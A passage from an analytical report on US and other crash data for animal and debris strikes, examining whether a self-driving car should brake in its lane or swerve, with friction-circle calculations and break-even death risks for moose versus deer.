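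The codes also contain little about the animal. FARS doesn't record its species, so IIHS relies on a review of 147 fatal animal crashes in nine states in 2000–02, in which 77% of the animals were deer. State records can have the same gap. Cowhig (2019), in *North Carolina Animal Related Crashes*, notes that the state's report form has a box for an animal but none for the species, although his department's analysis put deer at about 90%. Both sources are therefore of little help to a designer who wants separate rules for different species, such as moose and raccoons.

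### Counting drivers who missed the animal

In *Analysis of Deer Involvement in Missouri Traffic Crashes* (2003), the Missouri State Highway Patrol tried to count both crashes in which a vehicle hit a deer and crashes in which the driver avoided one. The state's crash file listed 4,200 crashes in 2002 that began with a vehicle hitting a deer, in which three people died and 322 were injured. The file had no data on drivers who crashed while avoiding a deer, so for those the Patrol had to use FARS, which covers only fatal crashes. FARS had the same three fatal strikes, plus one fatal crash in which the driver avoided the deer.

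| Missouri, 2002 | Struck a deer | Avoided a deer |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 3 | 1 |
| Injury crashes | 280 | Unknown |
| Damage-only crashes | 3,917 | Unknown |

The four fatal crashes in the top row are weak evidence that hitting deer is three times as deadly as avoiding them, or that a quarter of fatal deer crashes come from avoidance. One more fatal swerve would have raised the quarter to two fifths. The unknown crash totals matter more, since one death in 50 avoidance crashes would be 100 times the risk of one death in 5,000.

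FARS has a field that could help find the driver who missed the deer and hit the tree. For crashes since 2010, analysts have coded what each driver "maneuvered to avoid" just before that vehicle's first harmful event. Code 3 is a live animal, and other codes cover an object, bad road conditions, another vehicle, and a pedestrian or cyclist. CRSS has the same field. An analyst would select the vehicles with code 3 and remove those in crashes that began with an animal strike. The files are easy to get, and *Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) Processed Data* offers a cleaned-up public version for 2015 to 2024.

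Nobody seems to have published a national count from this field, though the AAA Foundation may have come close. It estimated that 300 people died in 2017 in crashes involving deer and other large animals, while IIHS reports 212 deaths that year for animals of every size. Some of the difference could be people who died avoiding an animal, but the Foundation's short description of its estimate isn't detailed enough to tell. Kasha and Tefft (2026) are running a study for the Foundation, due to finish at the end of 2026, that will use FARS and CRSS to examine both drivers who struck large animals and those who crashed trying to avoid them. Its results should be much more useful than the 37%.

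Published totals for deaths in animal crashes don't all measure the same thing. WGMD's *AAA* (2025), a radio station's story about the motoring club's autumn warning, gives 440 deaths a year from deer crashes and, in the next sentence, more than 1,900 deaths from animal crashes in ten years. The second figure matches the IIHS data, which add up to 1,920 deaths for 2014 to 2023, or about 192 a year. The first is more than twice that, so it is presumably based on a different definition or method.

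Even a careful count from the avoidance field would miss some real cases and include some false ones. The analyst can code only what is in the case material, and the options include "not reported" and "unknown". IIHS found that 93% of deaths in fixed-object crashes were in single-vehicle crashes, where there may be no surviving witness to mention a deer. A surviving driver who was looking at a phone has a reason to claim falsely that there was a deer.

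The categories also change. FARS used to have crash types for vehicles that left the road while avoiding a vehicle, pedestrian or animal. In 2023 NHTSA merged these into broader types such as "right roadside departure". NHTSA's CRSS manual already lists the merged scheme as discontinued. Someone plotting swerves by crash type could mistake the new coding for a sudden change in how people drive.

### The missing denominator

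Even with a perfect count of everyone who died after swerving, a designer would still need to know how many people swerved. *Exposure* is the amount of driving, or the number of encounters, that analysts divide crashes by to get a rate. For a choice between manoeuvres, the relevant exposure is the number of times drivers tried each one. Crash databases don't contain this number, because a successful swerve leaves nothing to report and many harmless strikes go unreported.

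The figures below are invented. They describe a million drivers who each meet a large animal and either brake in their lane or swerve.

| Invented figures | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Crashes in police files | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths per reported crash | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Deaths per driver | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

In this example, swerving is twice as dangerous as braking. An analyst who counts only deaths will conclude that it is half as dangerous. One who divides deaths by reported crashes will conclude that it is ten times as dangerous, because the police files include 20% of the drivers who braked but only 4% of those who swerved, the ones whose swerves went badly.

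The error can even change which manoeuvre looks safer. If 500,000 drivers had swerved instead of 200,000, and all the extra drivers had avoided a crash, the police files would be identical. But the risk of death from swerving would be 1 in 12,500, which is lower than the risk from braking.

Researchers can partly fill these gaps by using naturalistic studies to estimate how often drivers swerve and combining this with deaths from FARS. Surveys give a rougher idea. Shepparton News, an Australian paper, reported that one in five drivers admit they would swerve to avoid an animal. But what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do with half a second's warning, and it doesn't show how many swerves end safely. A company with self-driving cars can collect better data by logging every animal its cars detect and how they respond, including when no crash follows.

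A correct rate for human drivers might still be wrong for a computer. People who swerve may be going faster or have noticed the animal later than people who brake, so some of the difference in deaths would come from the situation rather than the manoeuvre. They may also be drunk. According to IIHS, 42% of drivers who died in fixed-object crashes in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, compared with 25% of drivers who died in other crashes. A sober person or a computer would probably do better with the same swerve. An analyst can partly correct for these differences by comparing drivers at similar speeds on similar roads, but police reports rarely record how far away the animal was when the driver first saw it.

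### How often forced choices happen

NHTSA gives total US driving in 2024 as 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or roughly 3.3 trillion. The rate of death in crashes that began with an animal strike was therefore:

3,294 billion miles ÷ 210 deaths ≈ 15.7 billion miles per death

That is about one death per 16 billion miles. All US road deaths come to one per 84 million miles, so these crashes account for about one in 190. The annual total also varies considerably, from 164 in 2021 to 234 in 2023. At the national rate, a fleet that had driven 200 million miles would have about 0.013 such deaths, so its operator could learn little about its rule for animals by waiting for them.

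This rate counts only deaths. Forced choices are far more common because they need not kill anyone. If the AAA Foundation's figure of 350,000 police-reported crashes is still roughly right, there is one for about every 9 million miles at 2024 levels of driving. State Farm's 1.4 million deer collisions would mean one every 2.4 million miles. Neither figure measures forced choices exactly. Some drivers hit a deer without seeing it or had an empty lane beside them, and other drivers faced a real choice and escaped unharmed. Still, a large fleet on rural roads would probably face forced choices regularly, even if nobody ever died in one.

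Iagnemma observed that collisions resembling a trolley problem, where a driver must choose between human victims, never turn up in the news or in court decisions. This is some evidence that such collisions are rare, but a reporter or a judge would not necessarily recognise one. A search of a large crash database would be better evidence, but there appears to be no published study of this kind.

One reason may be that the databases describe what happened and not what else could have happened. The closest thing to a search for dilemmas is a study by Alam and Zhang of self-driving cars in California, where companies must report each collision. They used a language model to sort 970 of these reports, from October 2014 to March 2026, into types of scenario. The largest group, with 266 reports, was a kind of rear-end crash, followed by conflicts at intersections (180) and during lane changes or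 merges (156). They weren't looking for dilemmas, and the reports would have been a poor source for finding them. The average score for how well a report captured the general situation was 0.97, but it was only 0.48 for the finer details of the interaction, which would include whether a car had two bad options.

An analyst could start with the avoidance field in FARS and pick out every driver who manoeuvred to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist and was then in a crash that killed somebody else. This would miss drivers who stayed on course and cases where everyone survived. It would also include drivers who never saw the person they hit, so the analyst would have to read the original police reports to find out which drivers had faced a choice.

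## Braking straight or swerving

Crash records leave out most of the drivers who swerved safely, so on their own they can't show whether a car should brake or swerve. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall starts instead from what tyres can do. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), she concludes that a car facing an unavoidable crash should always brake in a straight line. Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer she quotes, said in 2016 that the answer was "almost always" to slam on the brakes. Few people would dispute that, but if Davnall's stronger claim is right, a designer can leave swerving out of the specification.

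### Davnall's case for always braking straight

Davnall imagines a well-maintained car that is about to crash. It can brake in a straight line and hit one thing, or swerve while braking and hit another, and neither is a road vehicle. Unlike the Moral Machine's designers, she assumes the brakes work, because brakes on modern cars rarely fail without warning.

Most of the danger comes from the car's speed, so it matters how quickly the car can slow down. A tyre grips better when rolling than when sliding, because the part touching the road is momentarily still relative to it. The tyre can take only so much force before it starts to slide, and braking and steering share this limit because both act through the tyres. A car that swerves must therefore brake less hard than it could in a straight line, or it will skid. If it still hits something, it does so at a higher speed.

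A skidding car is harder for other people to predict, and it may spin and hit something side-on, where the front crumple zone can't protect the occupants. Davnall takes the risks of death from a 2010 report by D. C. Richards. When a crash changes a car's speed by 30 mph, about 3% of drivers die if the impact is frontal, and 25% if it is on their side of the car. At 40 mph the figures are 17% and 85%. The higher risks apply only if the car skids, spins and hits something on the occupied side, so a designer would also need to know how often a swerve ends that way.

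Swerving might still be justified if what is straight ahead mattered far more than what is to one side, but Davnall doubts that the car could detect the difference. Its sensors see a crowd from the side and can't count the people at the back. Pedestrians may jump into the path of the swerve. A grass verge may hide a ditch that rolls the car over, and a bush may hide a person. To learn anyone's age or state of health, every car would have to consult databases about everyone nearby at all times, which she considers a massive breach of privacy. Braking in a straight line gives the lowest impact speed the car can achieve, and other road users expect it.

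Davnall's rule is better summarized as "brake in your lane" than as "brake straight", because a car that brakes on a bend without steering will leave its lane. She thinks this problem is manageable, because cars take tight bends slowly and so have more grip left for steering.

Davnall's conclusion covers only crashes that involve a single vehicle. The hardest multi-vehicle case she considers comes from the philosophers Nyholm and Smids, who imagine a heavy truck leaving its lane and heading straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Davnall concedes that even braking to a standstill would do relatively little to soften a head-on crash with a truck. If the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, she thinks the car's safest course may be to mount the pavement and then make an emergency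 stop. On a crowded street, or if the truck is out of control, the car may have nowhere safe to go.

She still favours braking early, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck's driver gets more time to recover. Hard braking directly increases only the risk that a vehicle following too closely will hit the car from behind. But when several vehicles are involved, she no longer says "always" and claims only that an emergency-stop policy is "at least good enough to be worth considering". This is a large exception, since most roads have other vehicles on them. On the dark country road with the deer, her argument covers swerving right into the trees, but not left into the path of the oncoming car.

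### How braking and steering share the grip

Davnall writes that the braking and steering forces are "added together". They are, but they act at right angles, so they add like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(braking² + steering²) ≤ μg

Here braking and steering are the car's backward and sideways accelerations, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), and μ, the friction coefficient, measures how well the tyres grip the surface. Engineers call this limit the friction circle because the possible combinations of the two accelerations fill a circle on a graph. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) instead uses an ellipse to calculate how far and how fast a driver can turn the steering wheel before the tyres approach their limit.

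Because braking and steering forces act at right angles, a car that uses 60% of its grip for steering still has 80% available for braking, rather than the 40% that simple subtraction would give. A car that uses 20% for steering has 98% left. A violent swerve does take away most of the braking, as Davnall says, but a gentle one takes away almost none.

### How much road each manoeuvre needs

Two formulas give the shortest distances in which a car can stop or steer around something:

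distance to stop = v²/(2a)

distance to steer aside = v√(2w/a)

In these formulas, v is the car's speed, a is the greatest acceleration the tyres allow, and w is how far the car must move sideways. The square root in the second formula is the time the car needs to do so, and multiplying it by v gives the distance the car travels forward in that time.

At 25 m/s (56 mph) on a dry road with μ = 0.8, so that a is 7.85 m/s², a car needs about 40 m to stop but only 18 m to move 2 m sideways. Doubling the speed would double the steering distance and quadruple the stopping distance, so the advantage of steering grows with speed. The two distances are equal at about 40 km/h (25 mph). Below that speed, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer around the obstacle.

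At 25 m/s, an obstacle between 18 and 40 m away is one that the car can steer around but can't stop for. If it is 30 m away and the car only brakes, the car will hit it at:

√(v² − 2ad) = √(625 − 471) ≈ 12 m/s

That is about 28 mph, and the car has lost three quarters of its kinetic energy. Braking therefore helps a great deal even when it doesn't prevent the crash. A study that Davnall cites found that a pedestrian is more than twice as likely to die when hit by a car at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h.

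The car can also brake and steer at once. If it uses 98% of its grip to brake and 20% to steer, it reaches the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds, travelling at about 13 m/s, and by then it has moved 2 m to the side. In this idealised case it misses the obstacle and gives up almost no braking. Steering around an obstacle within the stopping distance must be sharp when the obstacle is 20 m away but not when it is 30 m away, contrary to Davnall's assumption that it must always be sharp.

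She also argues that if a car would still hit an obstacle at more than 50 mph after braking as hard as it can, any swerve sharp enough to avoid it would be "absurdly risky". The formulas don't support this at motorway speeds. A car doing 70 mph with an obstacle 30 m ahead will hit it at just over 50 mph if it only brakes. Moving 2 m aside within those 30 m is a hard manoeuvre, but it takes only about 55% of the car's grip.

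The road surface also matters. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry roads, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet roads, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.05 to 0.3 for ice. The table uses one value from each range and again assumes that the car is travelling at 25 m/s and moves 2 m aside.

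| Surface | μ | Distance to stop | Distance to steer aside | Speed at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 40 m | 18 m | 40 km/h |
| Wet | 0.7 | 46 m | 19 m | 38 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 127 m | 32 m | 23 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 319 m | 50 m | 14 km/h |

The case for steering looks strongest on ice, where most drivers would least like to try it, because the formulas assume that the car's estimate of its grip is exact. A car that estimates its grip for packed snow will start to steer around an obstacle 40 m ahead, having calculated that it has room to spare. If the road is actually icy, the car will slide into the obstacle, possibly sideways. Braking in a straight line depends less on an accurate estimate of μ.

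### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas start when the tyres begin to act, so they leave out the time a driver or computer takes to notice the danger. At 25 m/s, a car travels 12.5 m during a half-second delay. If the obstacle was originally 30 m away, the car has 17.5 m left, slightly too little to steer around it. Braking would still slow the car to about 19 m/s before the impact, whereas a car that only swerves, and starts too late, hits the obstacle at almost full speed and probably at an angle.

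The steering formula also leaves out the need to steer back. After moving 2 m aside, the car is still travelling sideways at 5.6 m/s, and cancelling that at full grip takes another 2 m of sideways movement. The car ends up 4 m from where it started, which is more than a typical lane width. On a narrow road it would be off the edge or in oncoming traffic. If the car must be pointing straight again by the time it has moved 2 m, it needs 25 m of road instead of 18, and steering takes less distance than stopping only above about 57 km/h.

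Real cars also take time to respond to the steering wheel. The US standard for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning, sets a minimum for this response. In the test in NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), a car coasting at 80 km/h on a dry surface must move at least 1.83 m sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering, and must not spin afterwards. The car travels about 24 m in that time, whereas the ideal formula gives 15 m. In proportion, a car that only just passed would need about 28 m in the example above, rather than 18 m. With the obstacle 30 m away, it would have to start steering in less than a tenth of a second. Many cars will do better than the minimum, but manufacturers should test the actual vehicle before using 18 m in a specification.

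*Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving* (Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues, 2014) uses more cautious assumptions for steering. The car moves a full lane width of 3.6 m with a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², and brakes at 9.81 m/s². Steering then needs less room than braking above 72 km/h (45 mph), or above about 79 km/h if 0.1 seconds is allowed for the steering to take effect. The speed at which steering starts to need less room could therefore be anywhere from 40 to nearly 80 km/h, depending on how far the car has to move and how quickly it responds. On distance alone, braking is the better choice on most city streets. On a fast road, a car will sometimes have room to steer around an obstacle but not enough room to stop.

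### What happened to drivers who swerved around debris

Crash records can help in deciding whether a car should swerve, since a car with room to swerve may still crash into something else. Some of the most useful records concern debris in the road, such as tyres and furniture. Drivers usually want to avoid debris, but hitting it is often survivable.

*The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016) estimated that 501 people died in debris crashes over those four years. Crashes in which a driver tried to avoid an object made up only about 15% of the total but caused 186 of the deaths (37%). In *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025), which covers 2018 to 2023, they made up 11% of debris crashes and caused 49% of the 433 deaths. The Foundation changed its method between the two studies and warns against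 comparing them, so the increase from 37% to 49% doesn't show that swerving has become more dangerous.

| Type of debris crash | Deaths, 2011–14 | Deaths per 1,000 crashes, 2011–14 | Deaths, 2018–23 | Deaths per 1,000 crashes, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and falling object collided | 107 | 1.4 | 101 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 208 | 2.2 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 186 | 5.9 | 210 | 6.1 |

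In the later study, a crash after avoiding an object was about seven times as likely to kill someone as a crash into an object lying in the road. This doesn't show that swerving is seven times as dangerous, because the study counted deaths per reported crash and, as with deer, the police never hear about many of the harmless encounters. The choice to swerve also depends on the object, since someone who would drive straight over a strip of tyre might well swerve around a refrigerator.

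The estimate of 210 deaths is also uncertain. National databases don't show whether an object in the road was really debris, so the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety read 901 police reports from Michigan to find out how often it was. Only seven described a fatal crash after a driver avoided an object, and five of those involved debris. For crashes of the same type with serious injuries, the share was only 23%. The Foundation found no significant difference between fatal and serious crashes overall, so it pooled them and used 28%. Using five out of seven would have raised the estimate to about 530 deaths. Pooling is reasonable with numbers this small, but the "nearly half" figure depends on it.

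Not everyone in the avoidance group swerved, either. Tefft briefly describes the 2010–14 crashes whose details he checked, and in a few from this group the car hit a rock or a fallen tree without swerving. Most of the drivers did swerve. One swerved around a garbage can, crossed three lanes and struck a guardrail. Another, also avoiding a garbage can, left the road and rolled over. Others hit concrete barriers, a telephone pole and a group of trees.

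These cases are better evidence than the percentages. A garbage can is unlikely to kill anyone in a car, and a driver who crosses three lanes to avoid one has steered far more than necessary. The data support little more than the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's conclusion that hitting debris may be less hazardous than a sudden manoeuvre "in some situations".

### How people brake and steer in an emergency

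Police reports are poor evidence of what drivers did just before a crash. One study of US crash data found no avoidance manoeuvre in 68% of crashes, but Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* that in-car recordings strongly contradict this. Police rely on witnesses and skid marks, so a driver who brakes without leaving a mark may appear to have done nothing.

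In recordings from a large naturalistic driving study in the United States, Sarkar and colleagues examined 286 events in which a driver was about to run into the car ahead. Drivers braked in 255 of the events and steered in 31, and only eight ended in a crash. The researchers judged from the video that 180 drivers had a feasible escape path, so at least 149 could have steered but braked instead. Many of them may not have known they had the option, since only 73 drivers had been paying attention to the road on their left and 44 to the road on their right.

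The team then trained a model to predict whether each driver would brake or steer. It was right about 96% of the time, compared with 89% for always guessing "brake". The most useful predictors included how long the driver's last glance lasted, when the driver noticed the danger, and whether there was an escape path. People's choices therefore seem to depend partly on where they happened to be looking, which gives a computer little reason to copy them.

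Braking evidently worked for nearly all of these drivers, but a slowing car still moves forward, which gives the driver behind more room than a stationary object would. In emergencies generally, drivers are more likely to brake than to steer, even though steering, alone or combined with braking, is more often the best manoeuvre.

*A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, which uses data from recorders in the cars, found that steering was the most common evasive action among cars that ran off the road, followed by braking. This doesn't contradict Sarkar and colleagues. Cars usually leave the road by steering, so any study of road departures will include a lot of it. More strikingly, evasive braking averaged only 0.41 g, or about 4 m/s². A driver who braked that gently from 25 m/s would reach an obstacle 30 m away at nearly 20 m/s, compared with 12 m/s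 under full braking.

Fatal run-off-road crashes appeared to increase when carmakers introduced anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. NHTSA (1999) set out a possible explanation. Without anti-lock brakes, drivers who panicked often locked the front wheels, and the car went straight however far they turned the steering wheel. Anti-lock brakes kept the steering working, so drivers could avoid another vehicle by steering off the road.

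NHTSA tested this idea with drivers on a track and in a simulator. On the track, drivers did both brake and steer in realistic emergencies, and sometimes steered too much. Drivers in the simulator did the same, but a significant number of the road departures there had other causes, and drivers with anti-lock brakes kept better control. The explanation is therefore partial at best, but it is still a useful warning to designers that a car with more control can also steer into danger.

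### What changes when a computer is driving

Stability control partly addresses Davnall's worry about skids. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, compared car models from just before and after manufacturers made it standard, using US crashes from 2013 to 2015. She found that it reduced the risk of a single-vehicle crash that begins with a rollover by 47.7%, after allowing for speed and vehicle type. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that it cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half, and of a fatal single-vehicle rollover by 72% for cars and 75% for SUVs. NHTSA's official estimates of its effectiveness against fatal crashes differ from these but are also large, at 38% for cars and 56% for light trucks and vans.

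The United States has required stability control on all new light vehicles since September 2011, but older cars stay on the road for years. IIHS cites a prediction that the share of registered vehicles with the system available won't reach 95% until 2032. Many of the drivers in the debris studies, especially the earlier one, therefore didn't have it. A modern car would probably spin or roll less often in the same swerve. But nobody measured these benefits in swerves specifically, and stability control can't create grip. If a computer steers or brakes harder than the friction circle allows, the system can stop the car from spinning but can't hold it to its planned path.

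Another problem is that drivers often don't know what is beside them, and all-round sensing helps with this. Ackermann and colleagues designed a system with a camera, a front radar and two rear radars that watches the nearest cars ahead and behind in the next lane. At the last point where braking could prevent the crash, the system predicts whether that lane will still be clear at the last point where steering could. If so, it waits and then swerves. Otherwise it brakes at once.

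In one simulation, a car doing 100 km/h came up behind a vehicle doing 25 km/h. When another car was approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h, the system swerved. When that car was doing 150 km/h, the system braked, even though the left lane was still clear at the moment of the decision. A human driver who checked the mirror then might have seen a gap and pulled out. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) describes another simulation, in which a car was 26 m behind a vehicle that braked suddenly. The car needed 42.3 m to avoid a crash by braking, and it successfully steered around the vehicle.

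Ackermann and colleagues make their system wait to give the driver a chance to react first. A driverless car has no such reason to wait. At 25 m/s and 30 m from an obstacle, it can brake fully for 0.7 seconds, slow to 19 m/s, and still have just enough room, by the ideal formula, to steer 2 m aside. It can check the next lane during that time and keep braking if it finds a car there, so considering the swerve doesn't lengthen the stop.

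Some of a computer's advantages favour braking, however. It can brake much harder than the 0.41 g average and start sooner, so it will stop in time, or hit things at low speed, in many cases where a human driver would have reason to swerve. Davnall also expects self-driving cars to be better than people at emergency stops. Even a good simulation of a swerve can't show how often real sensors would miss a motorcyclist in the next lane or misjudge a patch of wet leaves.

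### When a swerve is defensible

Davnall's rule is well justified in the case she describes, where the car will hit something whichever way it goes. Swerving then adds a risk of losing control, and the car seldom knows enough about the two possible victims to justify that risk. The rule is much weaker when swerving would probably avoid a collision. Her argument about missing information is also stronger for a grass verge, which may hide hazards, than for an empty paved lane in full view of the sensors.

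A designer could reasonably allow a swerve when all of these conditions hold:

- The car is already braking, and braking alone would still leave a crash likely to injure someone seriously. Missing a garbage can is not enough.
- The car can reach a paved path and straighten up within it, using well under the full grip that a cautious estimate of the surface allows.
- The sensors can see the whole of that path, and no vehicle or person is likely to enter it before the car has finished.
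- The expected harm of the swerve, including the chance that it fails, is still clearly lower than that of braking when the designer makes the grip worse and the delay longer.

A car on a motorway could meet these conditions if it came upon a stopped vehicle and had an empty lane beside it with nobody approaching from behind. The car on the dark country road could not meet them, because it has oncoming traffic on one side and a ditch and trees on the other.

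## Animal strikes: when to hit and when to avoid

The car on the dark country road has nowhere safe to swerve. If it had an empty paved lane beside it, the decision would depend on how dangerous the animal is to hit, and a moose is far more dangerous than a deer. Crash records are more useful for this choice than for most because drivers hit large animals often enough for researchers to estimate what share of strikes kill someone.

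### How many drivers hit animals, and how many get hurt

State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* estimates that US drivers made more than 1.6 million insurance claims for animal collisions between July 2025 and June 2026. Deer accounted for more than 1.1 million of the previous year's 1.7 million claims (State Farm, 2025). Not all of the 2025–26 claims involved a forced choice. Rodents come second on the company's list of animals, behind deer and ahead of dogs and cattle, but many of the rodent claims are probably for chewed wiring in parked cars, since drivers rarely make a claim for running over a mouse.

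Most animal strikes hurt nobody in the car. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that emergency departments treated 26,647 vehicle occupants a year in 2001 and 2002 after encounters with animals on the road. It also puts deaths at about 200 a year, including drivers who ran off the road while trying to avoid an animal.

In October 2026, Potter's *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year* reported newer figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. From 2020 to 2024, there were an average of 353,800 police-reported crashes, 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths a year, with motorcyclists making up nearly half of the deaths. That is about one death per 1,280 crashes, but a designer shouldn't use this rate as the risk of hitting an animal. Kasha and Tefft planned to include drivers who crashed while avoiding an animal. If the totals include them, they combine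 the risk of hitting an animal with the risk of avoiding one, and the designer needs to compare the two.

### Harm per strike in Maine

Maine has more moose than any other state except Alaska, and its police reports list moose and deer separately. CDC's *Injuries from Motor-Vehicle Collisions with Moose* analyses the state's reports from 2000 to 2004, which include 3,400 collisions with moose, 18,289 with deer and 827 with other animals.

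| Maine, 2000–04 | Moose | Deer and other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported strikes | 3,400 | 19,116 |
| Deaths | 14 | 3 |
| Other injuries | 789 | 794 |
| Strikes per death | about 240 | about 6,400 |
| Strikes per other injury | about 4 | about 24 |

A moose strike was about 26 times as likely to kill someone as a strike on another animal, and five to six times as likely to cause a lesser injury.

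### The break-even risk

The *break-even risk* is the risk of death from a swerve at which swerving and braking straight have equal expected harm. In the simplest version, deaths are the only harm that counts, braking always ends in a strike, and swerving always avoids the animal. The break-even risk is then the same as the risk of death from hitting the animal:

moose: 14 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 1 in 240

deer and other animals: 3 ÷ 19,116 ≈ 1 in 6,400

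If one swerve in 1,000 would kill somebody, in the car or outside it, the car should swerve around a moose but hit a deer. To use these figures, a designer only needs to know whether the risk of a swerve is above or below the threshold.

The second figure rests on three deaths, so chance could have changed it a lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 31,000 for deer and other animals, and from 1 in 145 to 1 in 440 for moose. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two groups is real, though its size is uncertain.

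Braking doesn't always end in a strike, and a swerving car may still hit the animal. If *h* is the risk of death from a strike, the break-even risk for everything else that can go wrong in the swerve is:

(chance of a strike when braking − chance of a strike when swerving) × *h*

In the invented deer example, the chance of a strike was 70% when braking and 10% when swerving. This 60-percentage-point difference lowers the break-even risk for the deer from 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 10,600. The less a swerve improves the chance of missing the animal, the safer the swerve has to be.

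### What the calculation assumes

It assumes the strike would be as deadly as the average one in Maine's files. A self-driving car's strike would probably be less deadly, because full braking from 56 mph roughly halves a car's speed within 30 m, and many human drivers brake much less hard. If the risk of death fell in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, which is only a guess, halving the speed would cut that risk by about three quarters compared with hitting the animal at 56 mph.

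The Maine totals also include motorcyclists, who have no windscreen or roof to protect them. *CDC*, a Bangor Daily News story from around that time, reports that four of the six people who had recently died in Maine moose crashes were on motorcycles. If half of the 14 deaths in the table were motorcyclists, the risk for everyone else would be about 1 in 490. The CDC also had no data on seat belts, so the risk to a belted passenger could be lower still.

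Unreported strikes bias the figures in the same direction. From 1997 to 2006, Minnesota had 45,421 reported deer crashes but removed 98,054 deer carcasses from its roads. If Maine's police also missed half of the deer strikes, and those killed nobody, the risk of a human death per deer strike would be half as high. Moose strikes probably go unreported less often, because a car that has hit a moose often can't be driven home.

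All of these corrections lower the break-even risk, so a swerve would have to be even safer than the simple calculation suggests. Counting injuries has a different effect. Maine publishes the number of its animal crashes at each level of severity for 2020 to 2024, along with federal estimates of what a crash at each level costs society, from $122,300 for a possible injury to about $10.1 million for a death. Using those estimates, the average harm to people is about $54,000 per moose strike and $5,800 per deer strike. Deaths account for nearly half of the moose figure but only about a ninth of the deer figure.

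A designer who counts only deaths will therefore miss most of the human harm from hitting deer. But swerves injure people too, so the designer has to count injuries from both strikes and swerves. Setting the prices and leaving out the animal both involve value judgments. If a deer counted for even one five-hundredth of a person, as in the invented example, its death would add more to the expected harm of a strike than the risk to human life does.

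### Later figures from Maine, Wisconsin and Lithuania

Other data show the same large gap between moose and deer. The figures for Maine in 2003–17 come from NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, which gives percentages rather than death counts. Wisconsin DOT's *Deer Crashes in Wisconsin* separates passenger vehicles from motorcycles. The Lithuanian figures come from *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* (Balčiauskas, Kučas and Balčiauskienė, 2024).

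| Records | Strikes | Deaths or fatal crashes | Strikes per death or fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine 2003–17, moose | 7,035 | 0.37% | about 270 |
| Maine 2003–17, deer | 50,281 | 0.02% | about 5,000 |
| Maine 2020–24, moose | 1,209 | 3 | about 400 |
| Maine 2020–24, deer | 30,322 | 2 | about 15,000 |
| Lithuania 2002–22, moose | 2,708 | 14 | about 190 |
| Lithuania 2002–22, roe deer | 29,256 | 2 | about 15,000 |
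| Wisconsin 2025, deer, passenger vehicles only | 17,717 | 2 | about 8,900 |

The 2003–17 series isn't a fully independent check, because it shares two years with the first one. Its figure for deer is also heavily rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 6,700. But unlike the other series, it includes an estimate adjusted for speed, in which the odds of death were still 13 times higher for a moose than for a deer. The unadjusted ratio is about 18, so speed may explain some of the gap but not most of it.

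Lithuania's roe deer weigh about 28 kg on average, much less than the deer in Maine, so its low figure for deer isn't a precise match. Lithuania's moose figure is close to Maine's despite the different roads and cars.

Judging by Maine's vehicle tables, both of the state's fatal deer crashes in 2020–24 involved motorcycles. If so, nobody in a car or truck died in about 30,000 deer strikes. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that hasn't happened in *n* tries probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 10,000. Wisconsin's two deaths in 17,717 crashes are compatible with that. For a self-driving car, 1 in 10,000 is therefore a more sensible break-even risk for a deer than 1 in 6,400. For a moose, between 1 in 240 and 1 in 500 is reasonable.

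### How a moose gets into the car

A moose can stand 7.5 feet tall at the shoulder and weigh 1,600 lb. According to the CDC, a car usually hits the moose's legs, and the body then rolls onto the bonnet, often collapsing the windscreen and roof. According to NEJM Clinician, the moose's centre of gravity may be higher than the bonnet, so the impact can throw the animal into the passenger compartment. The front of the car absorbs most of the energy in an ordinary frontal crash, but in a moose strike it hits little except the legs.

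The vehicle's height therefore matters. In the Maine data, 38% of car drivers who hit a moose were injured, compared with 10% of drivers of larger vehicles such as SUVs, trucks and buses. The break-even risk could be much higher for a low saloon car than for a van, even if both have the same software.

Occupants were also 1.9 times as likely to be injured where the posted speed limit was above 40 mph. The limit is probably a weak measure of speed's effect, since drivers often travel above or below it and may brake before they hit the moose. The main statistical model doesn't include the speed limit because the crash and driver files were hard to merge.

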